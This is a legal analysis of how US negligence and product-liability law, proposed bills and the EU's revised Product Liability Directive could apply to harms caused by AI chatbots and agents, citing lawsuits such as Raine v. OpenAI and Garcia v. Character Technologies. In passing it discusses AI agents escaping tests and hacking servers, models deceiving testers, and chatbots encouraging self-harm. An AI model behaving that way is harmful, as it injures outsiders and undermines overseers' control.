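Until a legislature passes such a statute, courts will decide most claims about harmful AI under the ordinary law of negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks they should keep doing so, with two changes that judges could make themselves. Most scholars of AI liability would instead rely mainly on strict, product or vicarious liability.

He objects that vicarious liability depends on how the model behaved, when the important question is how the company behaved. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because it relied on a database that the developer had filled without checking. A careful human adviser would also have relied on the database, so a court applying a rule modelled on employment would find no fault, and the user would get nothing. Under negligence, the user can sue the developer for its own carelessness. Vicarious liability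 therefore cannot replace negligence, but the example is no reason against having both.

### From training to release

Negligence covers anything a developer does that foreseeably endangers people or property, whether or not it sells the model. An insider might steal a badly guarded model and use it to attack a power grid. A developer might lend a model to an outside tester without vetting the tester's staff, even though it considers the model too dangerous to sell. It might also publish a model for anyone to download, or lose control of one during a test, as OpenAI did. Ramakrishnan points out that the specialised rules leave gaps in such cases. Product liability normally requires a sale or other commercial distribution, and vicarious liability ends once the model has left the developer's control.

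In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the 2001 anthrax letters, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling anthrax owes the public a duty to guard against theft and misuse. A developer storing a model that can attack infrastructure is in a similar position, at least if the court accepts that such an attack was foreseeable.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

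Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability concerns small decisions about how a model behaves, such as how freely it should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a few want to harm themselves. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm and earns nothing extra when the answer helps a parent avoid an overdose, so its cheapest option is to make the model refuse. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable, and a jury can consider the benefit to parents when deciding that.

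The usual reply, which Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil both give, is that governments should pay for the benefits and developers should pay for the harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to AI subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't change the developer's choice about whether its model answers medical questions, because the developer keeps the subsidy either way and still saves money by refusing. Only a payment tied to particular useful answers would help, and that would be extremely hard to run.

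That answer is convincing for information, because the same words can help one person and harm another. It is much less convincing for agents, because hardly anyone benefits when an agent breaks into a company's servers. Ramakrishnan largely accepts this. He says strict liability confined to egregious malfunctions could mostly avoid his objection, but thinks negligence can achieve nearly the same result while giving companies a better reason to guard against disasters too large for them to pay for. Under negligence, unlike strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that thorough testing might protect the company in court after a catastrophe.

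### A duty to prevent fraud and other wrongs by AI agents

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a classic example of the economic loss rule, accountants carelessly certified a company's misleading accounts, and a lender that relied on them lost its money. New York's highest court held that the accountants owed the lender no duty of care. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and recites plausible market tips. Someone who loses money by buying shares on the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader, and existing law treats a developer whose AI agent swindles a pensioner the same way. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot draws them into sexual conversation usually has no negligence claim either.

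A general duty to avoid causing financial or emotional harm would be too broad. Some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, but few people would want a court to award those users damages. A general duty to avoid enabling fraud could expose a programming teacher to liability if a pupil later committed fraud.

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a narrower duty. A court would first ask whether the agent's conduct would have been an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human had done it. If so, the court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care to avoid creating and releasing an agent that does such things. The developer would be liable only if it had failed to take such care and that failure caused the loss, but it would then have to pay even if the victim lost only money or suffered only distress.

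This reform matters a great deal for hacking. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, because the emails had not damaged or impaired its computers. The court did not count Intel's spending on trying to block the emails as such harm. An organisation that pays investigators after an intrusion that broke nothing has much the same problem. Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and require developers to take care to prevent their models from doing what the Act forbids.

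A victim could then win by proving carelessness, without proving that anyone at the company intended the access. But Congress chose to require intent, and it barred civil suits under the Act for negligent software design. A cautious judge might well say that only Congress should reverse those choices.

Ramakrishnan gives several reasons why judges have the authority to create such a duty. One is that developers have promised governments to guard against this kind of behaviour. This reason is fairly weak because the victims seldom relied on those promises, as he more or less admits. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers better support. An investment bank's employee had defrauded an outsider, and New York's highest court let the victim sue the bank for negligent supervision, although the loss was purely financial. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known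 that the employee might commit fraud. Frontier models have deceived people in tests, so developers have had comparable warnings.

### When the accident is evidence of carelessness

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a man named Byrne was walking past a flour dealer's premises in Liverpool when a barrel fell on him from an upper window. Byrne could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The English court held that he did not need to, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, so the dealer had to explain what had happened. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

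American courts use two main versions of res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the fact that an accident happened. The older version applies when the thing that caused the injury was under the defendant's exclusive control. The newer one applies when that type of accident ordinarily happens because of negligence by a class of actors that includes the defendant. Ramakrishnan thinks the control test is of little use for AI because it does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. He prefers the newer version but thinks judges need more guidance on which kinds of model behaviour suggest negligence.

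Ramakrishnan's second reform, a malfunction doctrine, supplies that guidance. Normally, the judge ends a civil trial if the plaintiff hasn't produced enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept each part of her claim. To get the question of breach to the jury under the doctrine, she would only have to show that the model behaved in a plainly wrongful way, for example by encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. If the judge decided that this was a malfunction, the jury could find that the developer had breached its duty, even if the plaintiff had no expert witness or internal documents. The jury could also reject the claim based on the developer's evidence of its precautions. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation and damage.

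In a stronger version, the jury would have to find a breach unless the developer proved that it took reasonable care. This could decide cases where the evidence is evenly balanced or mostly gone.

Courts would also need to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could include conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or conduct that violates a clear safety expectation of users or outsiders. They could instead compare the conduct with what the developer specifically intended, though this might encourage developers to describe their intentions vaguely. Ramakrishnan would let judges start without a precise definition, as they did with "defect" in early product cases.

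A plaintiff with a good claim could often find evidence of carelessness, but finding it might be expensive. Many of the top experts on frontier models work for developers or used to, and some still own shares in them. Independent testers rely on developers for access to the models. A plaintiff may therefore struggle to hire an expert, and a developer that knows this can offer her a smaller settlement.

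Similarly, the law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the car's data.

The doctrine fits AI models less well than it fits barrels. A barrel falling from a window suggests carelessness because careful warehouses hardly ever drop them. If agents at even the most careful developers occasionally break out of their tests, a breakout is weaker evidence that any one developer was careless. Ramakrishnan would reply that a developer whose model malfunctions so badly either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This argument works well for gross and repeated failures, but less well for a rare failure that good testing would probably have missed.

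### How a judge would decide what care was reasonable

The jury usually decides whether a defendant took reasonable care, but the judge decides what evidence the jury hears and whether there is enough to support a verdict. Industry custom is often the most useful evidence. If most developers test their models for hacking ability before release and one does not, a jury can infer that the test was practical and affordable, and that the company skipped it to save money.

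A company can be liable for negligence even if it followed the custom of its industry. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs nearby had heard the weather warnings and taken shelter. The owners of the two tugs argued that companies did not generally supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

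This rule is especially valuable for frontier AI, where the custom may be only what a few competing companies happen to do. But it depends on someone being able to identify a missing precaution, like the radio, which was cheap and plainly useful. For AI, that precaution might be cutting a dangerous test off from the internet, but it is hard to name an equivalent for a model that deceives its testers.

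Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further for catastrophic harm. A developer would owe extra damages, or its directors would be personally liable, if it did not use a safety precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the catastrophe. The most careful company would in effect set the standard for the rest.

Statutes and technical standards can also guide the court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Complying with the statute is usually necessary to avoid liability, but not sufficient. Voluntary standards carry less weight, and the existing ones are vague. The best-known American one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. In *AI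 Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi quotes his earlier complaint that much of this framework "remains underdetermined" and that it is not a checklist. A plaintiff would find it hard to show that a company had violated such a document, and a company could claim to have followed it while doing very little.

A developer's own published safety framework may be more useful. California and New York require large frontier developers to publish their safety procedures, including how they guard against models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. American courts generally let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules, but they don't treat those rules as the legal standard, because that would punish companies for promising more than the law requires. A broken promise still shows that the company knew of the danger and considered the precaution feasible.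 But a company that expects lawsuits will promise as little as it can.

### Testing a hacking model with its safeguards off

A developer testing how well its model can hack has a good reason to switch off the safeguards, because they would mask what the model can do. A judge would probably not treat that choice as negligent in itself. The dispute would be over what the developer used in place of the safeguards, such as a sealed network or staff with orders to stop the test at the first sign of trouble.

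Suppose the developer left the test connected to the internet through a restricted link because sealing it off completely would have cost $3 million. The victim's expert says the link created a 10% chance of an intrusion costing outsiders $50 million. By that estimate, the expected harm was $5 million, so leaving the link open was negligent under Hand's formula. The developer's expert puts the chance at 1%, which makes the expected harm $500,000 and the decision reasonable. Neither expert can base an estimate on a long record of past accidents.

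The jury would probably rely more on evidence that it can judge for itself, such as whether other developers seal off such tests and what the company's framework had promised. Even if every developer leaves a link open, the jury could find the whole industry careless under *The T.J. Hooper*. The most damaging evidence might be simple, for instance that employees saw an alert about the agents and let the test continue.

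The malfunction doctrine would help the victim if little of this evidence came out. Breaking into another company's servers would be a crime if a person did it, so proof of the break-in would be enough to send the question of breach of duty to a jury.

The victim would also have to show that the particular failing caused the intrusion. This is easy if the failing was the internet link, because a sealed network would have kept the agents in. If the failing was a slow response to an alert, the victim would have to show that stopping the test when the alert came would have prevented the intrusion.

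The case could still fail on the element of damage. If the victim lost only staff time and investigators' fees, the claim would probably depend on Ramakrishnan's first reform, and the court would have to extend the duty to agents that escape as well as those a company releases.

### Proof inside a closed laboratory

Companies hold most of the evidence of what they did wrong. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) proposes avoiding this problem by focusing on defects in the product instead of developers' "often-opaque practices".

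American plaintiffs have a strong tool in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Some make detailed allegations even before discovery. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege in their complaint that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly. A jury can resolve that dispute without understanding how a neural network works. Ramakrishnan compares this to ordinary cases about human error, in which courts look at training and accident rates without needing a theory of the brain.

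Causation is harder to prove. A victim who shows that a developer skipped a test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury, and with an opaque model nobody may know what the test would have found. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The Second Circuit reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. Not every court relaxes the requirement this way, and the reasoning fits an overdose better than a skipped test, because the test might have found nothing.

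### Immature norms and hindsight

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs will therefore have to prove negligence, which is harder while people disagree about which safety practices are reasonable. Calo nevertheless expects negligence liability to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. The newsletter fathomai notes that claims over stolen data, which offer a model, often rest on a failure to take available precautions, such as installing firewalls or fixing known flaws. Courts can judge companies by these precautions because security specialists largely agree on the basics.

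Because AI is new, Choi would instead use strict liability for now and move away from it as AI work becomes an ordinary part of society. Courts would then apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care where experts have come to agree on basic precautions, and the malpractice standard used for professionals such as doctors where the work still depends on judgement. This fits his wider aim in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) of turning attention from AI systems to the people who build and test them.

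The malpractice standard has a serious drawback for frontier AI, because it would let a small industry set its own standard of care. Courts usually judge doctors by what competent doctors accept, so a doctor who chooses one of two accepted treatments is generally not liable, even if a jury would have preferred the other. Applying this rule to AI developers would protect honest judgement calls, but it would also weaken *The T.J. Hooper*. Sharma (2025) wants AI engineering to become a true profession with its own governing institutions, and thinks changing the standard of care alone is unlikely to reform how developers work.

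The practical difference between Choi and Ramakrishnan is who bears the losses while the norms are forming. Under ordinary negligence, early victims will often bear them, because they cannot yet point to an accepted precaution that the company skipped. The malfunction doctrine would help people injured by plainly wrongful behaviour, but not by a plausible mistake, such as a reasonable but wrong diagnosis.

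Companies, for their part, complain that jurors judge precautions already knowing that harm occurred. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of such knowledge in a 1995 experiment about a city deciding whether to take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of the participants who judged the decision beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify more precautions. A majority of those who judged it after a flood found the decision not to take them negligent. A procedure meant to reduce this hindsight bias made no significant difference.

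Judges can dismiss weak claims before a jury hears them, and Ramakrishnan thinks they may often need to when a claim would discourage useful capabilities. A developer can also record its risk estimates before a test, so that the jury can see what the developer knew at the time. But the malfunction doctrine makes hindsight bias worse, because it encourages jurors to infer carelessness from a bad outcome. Weil favours strict liability partly because courts would not have to decide whether a developer was careless.

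### The decision to build or release

The activity problem remains. Negligence gives a careful company no reason to ask whether it should be doing the activity at all. Ramakrishnan replies that choosing to release a dangerous model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that defended itself by saying it could neither predict nor prevent its model's dangerous behaviour would struggle to argue that releasing the model was reasonable. Ramakrishnan has found no AI developer that has tried this defence, and says they have all argued that they took reasonable precautions.

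He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a ball hit out of an English cricket ground had injured a woman in the road. One of the judges, Lord Reid, said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. The woman still lost, because balls so rarely left the ground that the risk was small.

Her case shows the limit of Ramakrishnan's reply. Negligence law can stop an activity whose risk is unreasonable, but a developer that releases a model with a small, justified chance of disaster would, like the cricket club, owe its victims nothing.

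## Treat AI systems as products

Even a careful developer can lose under product liability, because the court examines what the company made instead of how it behaved. Someone scalded by a kettle that splits open does not have to find out who made a mistake at the factory. Many of the families suing AI companies want courts to treat chatbots as products too, and several legislators have proposed bills that would require it.

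### Defects and how courts test for them

American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one kettle's heating element. The maker pays for the resulting harm even if its quality control was excellent, so liability for these defects really is strict. A design defect makes every unit unsafe. A warning defect is missing or inadequate information about a danger that the maker should have foreseen.

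Most claims about AI concern design, and courts have two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the product's dangers against its usefulness. Many states also require the plaintiff to offer a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have made the product safer without making it much less useful.

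California plaintiffs can use either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer expectations test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors have a fair idea of what a chatbot should not tell a suicidal child, but much less idea of how safely an AI agent with network access should behave. In a hacking case, courts would therefore probably apply the risk-utility test, with experts testifying for both sides.

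A plaintiff could also argue that an agent's misbehaviour is a manufacturing defect. Developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and an agent that breaks into a server has arguably departed from its intended design. If a court agreed, the developer would be liable however careful it had been, and the plaintiff would not need to propose a safer design. But this category is meant for the occasional unit that is made incorrectly, and every copy of a model is the same, so I would not expect many judges to apply it here.

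### What a safer chatbot would look like

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes strict liability claims for both defective design and failure to warn. The natural alternative to the allegedly defective design is a ChatGPT that intervenes when a user describes a plan to kill himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents say OpenAI could already stop, redirect or flag dangerous conversations, as it did with requests for copyrighted material. They also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of their son Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI could have built the safer design just by connecting those flags to something that changed the conversation.

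OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that Adam had shown risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides can use those referrals, which show that a safeguard was working but also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

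A developer would also argue that the alternative makes the product worse for everyone else. Suppose a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day, and 10,000 of them involve someone in real danger. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would interrupt 9,000 people in danger and about 50,000 others, many of them writing fiction or grieving for a friend. If it ends those conversations, about 85% of the people it cuts off will be in no danger.

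The plaintiff can instead propose a milder change, such as showing a crisis line's number and refusing to discuss methods. But the milder the change, the easier it is for the developer to argue that this user would have died anyway. A good lawyer would look for a change that barely affects the novelist and might still have saved Adam, such as sending an account to a human reviewer after dozens of flags. A lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University similarly claims that ChatGPT should have alerted a human to the gunman's plans, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026).

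All this is close to what a court does under Hand's formula, so product liability for bad design is less strict than its reputation suggests. The alternative-design requirement also creates a problem specific to frontier AI. If nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model that doesn't deceive people, the plaintiff has no alternative design to offer, and the developer may win.

### Product, service or speech

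A company that sells a defective product can be strictly liable, while one that provides a service is usually liable only if it was negligent. The First Amendment gives speech further protection. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Classification as a product or service could also affect punitive damages. Rinkerman notes that courts in product cases have awarded them against companies that knew of an increased risk and failed to study it properly.

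Older cases are hard to apply to chatbots. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the publisher was not strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. A chatbot describing a mushroom resembles the encyclopedia, but an agent running code on someone's computer is much more like the compass.

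The leading American ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, to dismiss the case, arguing that free speech barred the claims and that product liability does not apply to services or ideas. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, it also argued that software is not a tangible good.

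On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that courts don't generally treat ideas and words as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), for instance, a Connecticut court had dismissed a mother's claim that the video game *Mortal Kombat* inspired a player to stab her son. But in 2022 a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed a defect in the app. Conway reasoned similarly and held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas expressed in it.

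That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to flattery, which results from how a company trains its model yet reaches the user only as words. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads *Garcia* as being about how the chatbot was built to interact with users, not what any one message expressed. Plaintiffs will describe everything they can as design.

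Conway also allowed the failure-to-warn claim, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. She let Garcia sue Google for allegedly making a defective component and for allegedly helping Character Technologies despite internal reports about the underlying model. Garcia alleged that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and then returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company". If that is true, holding only Character Technologies liable would not have deterred anyone.

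The ruling is a limited precedent. Conway decided only whether the case could continue, and *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that she treated the app as a product for that purpose without making a final ruling that it is one. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, because she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately and the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, on largely undisclosed terms.

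### The ChatGPT cases in California

The next important ruling may come from California. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines' case. OpenAI supported the petition, and Adam's father opposed it. The order and the plaintiffs' supporting brief appear in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the brief, the plaintiffs argue that Adam and other users became dependent on ChatGPT because of features such as a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels.

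By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

In one of the original twelve cases, the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother after conversations that allegedly fed his delusions, and a bank is suing in state court on behalf of her estate. Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 the federal judge let that suit proceed alongside the state case, but the ruling dealt only with the overlap between the two suits, Courthouse News reports.

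The closest thing to a verdict comes from a social media case. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The case shows that plaintiffs can persuade a jury to blame software design without first proving that an app is a product. It does not settle that question, because the finding was negligence.

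### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a website isn't liable for a reader's comment. This defence is a poor fit for chatbots such as ChatGPT, which compose their own replies. The complaint in the Florida State case already argues against the defence on the same ground, that OpenAI is responsible for creating what ChatGPT tells people. A developer could respond that the model only recombines its training data and the user's prompt, but that reasoning would also make most human authors immune. The defence is more plausible when a chatbot only reproduces a web page.

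Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) explains that, even for ordinary platforms, Section 230 does not bar claims about the platform's own design. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the judge in the social media trial repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. The judge later rejected the Section 230 and First Amendment defences because the claims concerned design.

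Free speech is the more serious defence. Users have a right to receive information whether or not a model has any right to speak, and the *Garcia* court let Character Technologies invoke that right on their behalf. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the concern that without any protection for chatbot output, a government could dictate chatbots' answers on politically contested subjects. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* raises the same concern as Ramakrishnan, that broad liability would lead developers to withhold useful information.

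Conway said the defendants had failed to explain why a language model's output is speech, and that she was not prepared to treat it as speech at that stage. The Florida State case raises the issue again. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October a victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

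These defences matter far less when an agent hacks someone, because a developer would struggle to argue that breaking into a server is protected expression. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government may regulate what code does.

### Three bills compared

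A legislature can declare by statute that AI systems are products, as the European Union has done for software in its new product liability directive. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a federal bill to do this, the AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for the states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. New Jersey's Assembly is considering A5607, which Giella (2026) describes in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*.

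| | AI LEAD Act | Institute's model bill | New Jersey A5607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Almost any AI system | Frontier models | Chatbots, including general-purpose ones |
| Who may have to pay | The developer, and in some cases the deployer | The developer, distributors and deployers | Chatbot developers and distributors |
| Must the victim prove a defect? | Yes, for strict liability | Yes | Apparently not |
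| Does taking care protect the company? | Not from strict liability | It counts towards whether the model was defective | No |
| Who can sue | Attorneys general and individuals | Whoever can sue under the state's product law | Users |
| Stage | Introduced September 2025 | Model text for states | In an Assembly committee in November 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act lets a claimant win by proving careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The last ground is strict liability and covers foreseeable misuse, which would weaken a developer's argument that a teenager had broken its terms of use. A claimant alleging a design defect has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". That exception might help claimants where nobody knows how to build a safer model, if a judge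 were willing to call a whole generation of models manifestly unreasonable.

The bill ties the alternative-design requirement to its clause on careless design but not to its strict liability clause, so lawyers would argue over whether strict liability claimants have to meet it. Another clause lets a court infer a defect when the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, much like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, and would leave stronger state protections in place.

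The Act is lenient toward deployers. The court must dismiss them once a solvent developer is in the case, unless they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, in which case they are liable as developers. They are also liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would leave each state's defect tests in place but list what courts should consider when applying them, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, whether the developer tested it under realistic conditions, and how well the developer protected it from theft. A developer would have to keep its safety records for at least six years, and if it could not produce them, the court could assume they were unfavourable. The bill goes further than California's AB 316 because a company could not defend itself by showing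 that the model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design".

Most of these factors concern the developer's conduct, so plaintiffs at trial would again have to examine the opaque practices that Sharkey wanted them to avoid. The rule on missing records partly offsets this drawback, but a company with complete records and a dangerous model might still do well at trial.

New Jersey's bill covers only chatbots, but it may contain the strictest rule of the three. Providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user", and could be liable despite taking all reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability clause also applies regardless of care, but the claimant must first prove a defect. New Jersey's duty, as Giella describes it, depends on the injury alone. Read literally, it would make a provider liable when a user follows a chatbot's sound recipe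 and burns himself on hot oil. Courts might well read in a defect requirement to avoid such results. If they did not, the bill would create strict liability for chatbots under the name of product liability, and legislators should debate it on that basis.

### Harm to outsiders, internal use and stolen models

Product law developed around buyers. Most states now let injured bystanders sue too, so the estate of Soelberg's mother is not barred from suing merely because she never used ChatGPT. But the law's tests still suit customers best. A hospital has no consumer expectations about an agent it never chose to use. Warnings protect only the people who read them, so a disclaimer shown to a user will not keep that user's agent out of the hospital's computers. Yet in 2025 a Georgia court cleared OpenAI of defaming a man about whom ChatGPT had invented facts, partly because of its disclaimers to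 users, according to Quinn Emanuel.

The Hugging Face breach exposes a larger gap, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no sale was involved. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines a developer broadly enough to include a company that builds a system for its own use. Yet the Act's strict liability clause requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and a system being tested internally has not been sold or distributed. The victim might still be able to sue for careless design, but would again have to prove negligence.

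Hugging Face might not be able to bring even that claim. The heading of the Act's main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause on who may sue lists attorneys general and individuals. Elsewhere, the Act distinguishes individuals from corporations. A court could perhaps read the clause to cover companies, since the definition of a claimant includes them, and the sponsors could fix the problem with one word. New Jersey's bill would not help Hugging Face either, because the company was not using the chatbot.

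Theft raises the same difficulty, because the developer never sold the thief anything. The Institute's bill comes closest to covering theft, since poor security for a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts towards a finding that the model was defective. But the bill leaves the state's existing doctrines in force, and a developer could argue that those doctrines apply only to products it chose to release. A sentence extending the bill to internal use and theft would remove the doubt.

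Another obstacle is the economic loss rule, which limits product liability claims for purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court refused to allow a product liability claim over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, because the buyer could have negotiated a better warranty. That reasoning makes sense between two companies with a contract, but little sense for a firm hacked by an agent, because the firm never had a chance to negotiate. Courts still tend to apply the rule to strangers, partly because they fear that one accident could produce too many plaintiffs, and they disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. The Institute's bill leaves the rule as it is, so a hacked company that lost only business might not recover its losses even if it proved a defect.

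## Make harm easier to prove: the European approach

Many victims of a faulty AI system cannot show what went wrong inside someone else's software, so they will never get to argue about which losses count. European lawmakers have treated this difficulty of proof as the main problem to solve. It reduces prevention as well as compensation, because a company has less reason to fix its security holes when victims can prove only a fraction of the harm.

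The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, after December 8, 2026. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each member state must then pass its own law.

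### What counts as a product

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, so European courts can skip most of the American argument over whether software is a product or a service. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on another developer's system. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and if a developer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

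Information does not count as a product, however, according to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles. The EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted the old law this way in a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone. A health column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot made the same mistake, a court would have to decide whether the software was defective or only the information was wrong.

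The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts an open-source model online therefore isn't liable under the directive, but a company that builds the model into a paid product is liable for harm caused by the model's defects. Supplying software in exchange for users' personal data also generally counts as commercial.

Whether the exemption applies is less clear when a large company gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its other services. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, considers the similar case of a free tool on a company's website and suspects that the business context matters more than the fact that the tool is free. Many open-weight models might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because their licences restrict what people may do with them, while the recitals describe open-source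 software as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute.

### Which losses it covers

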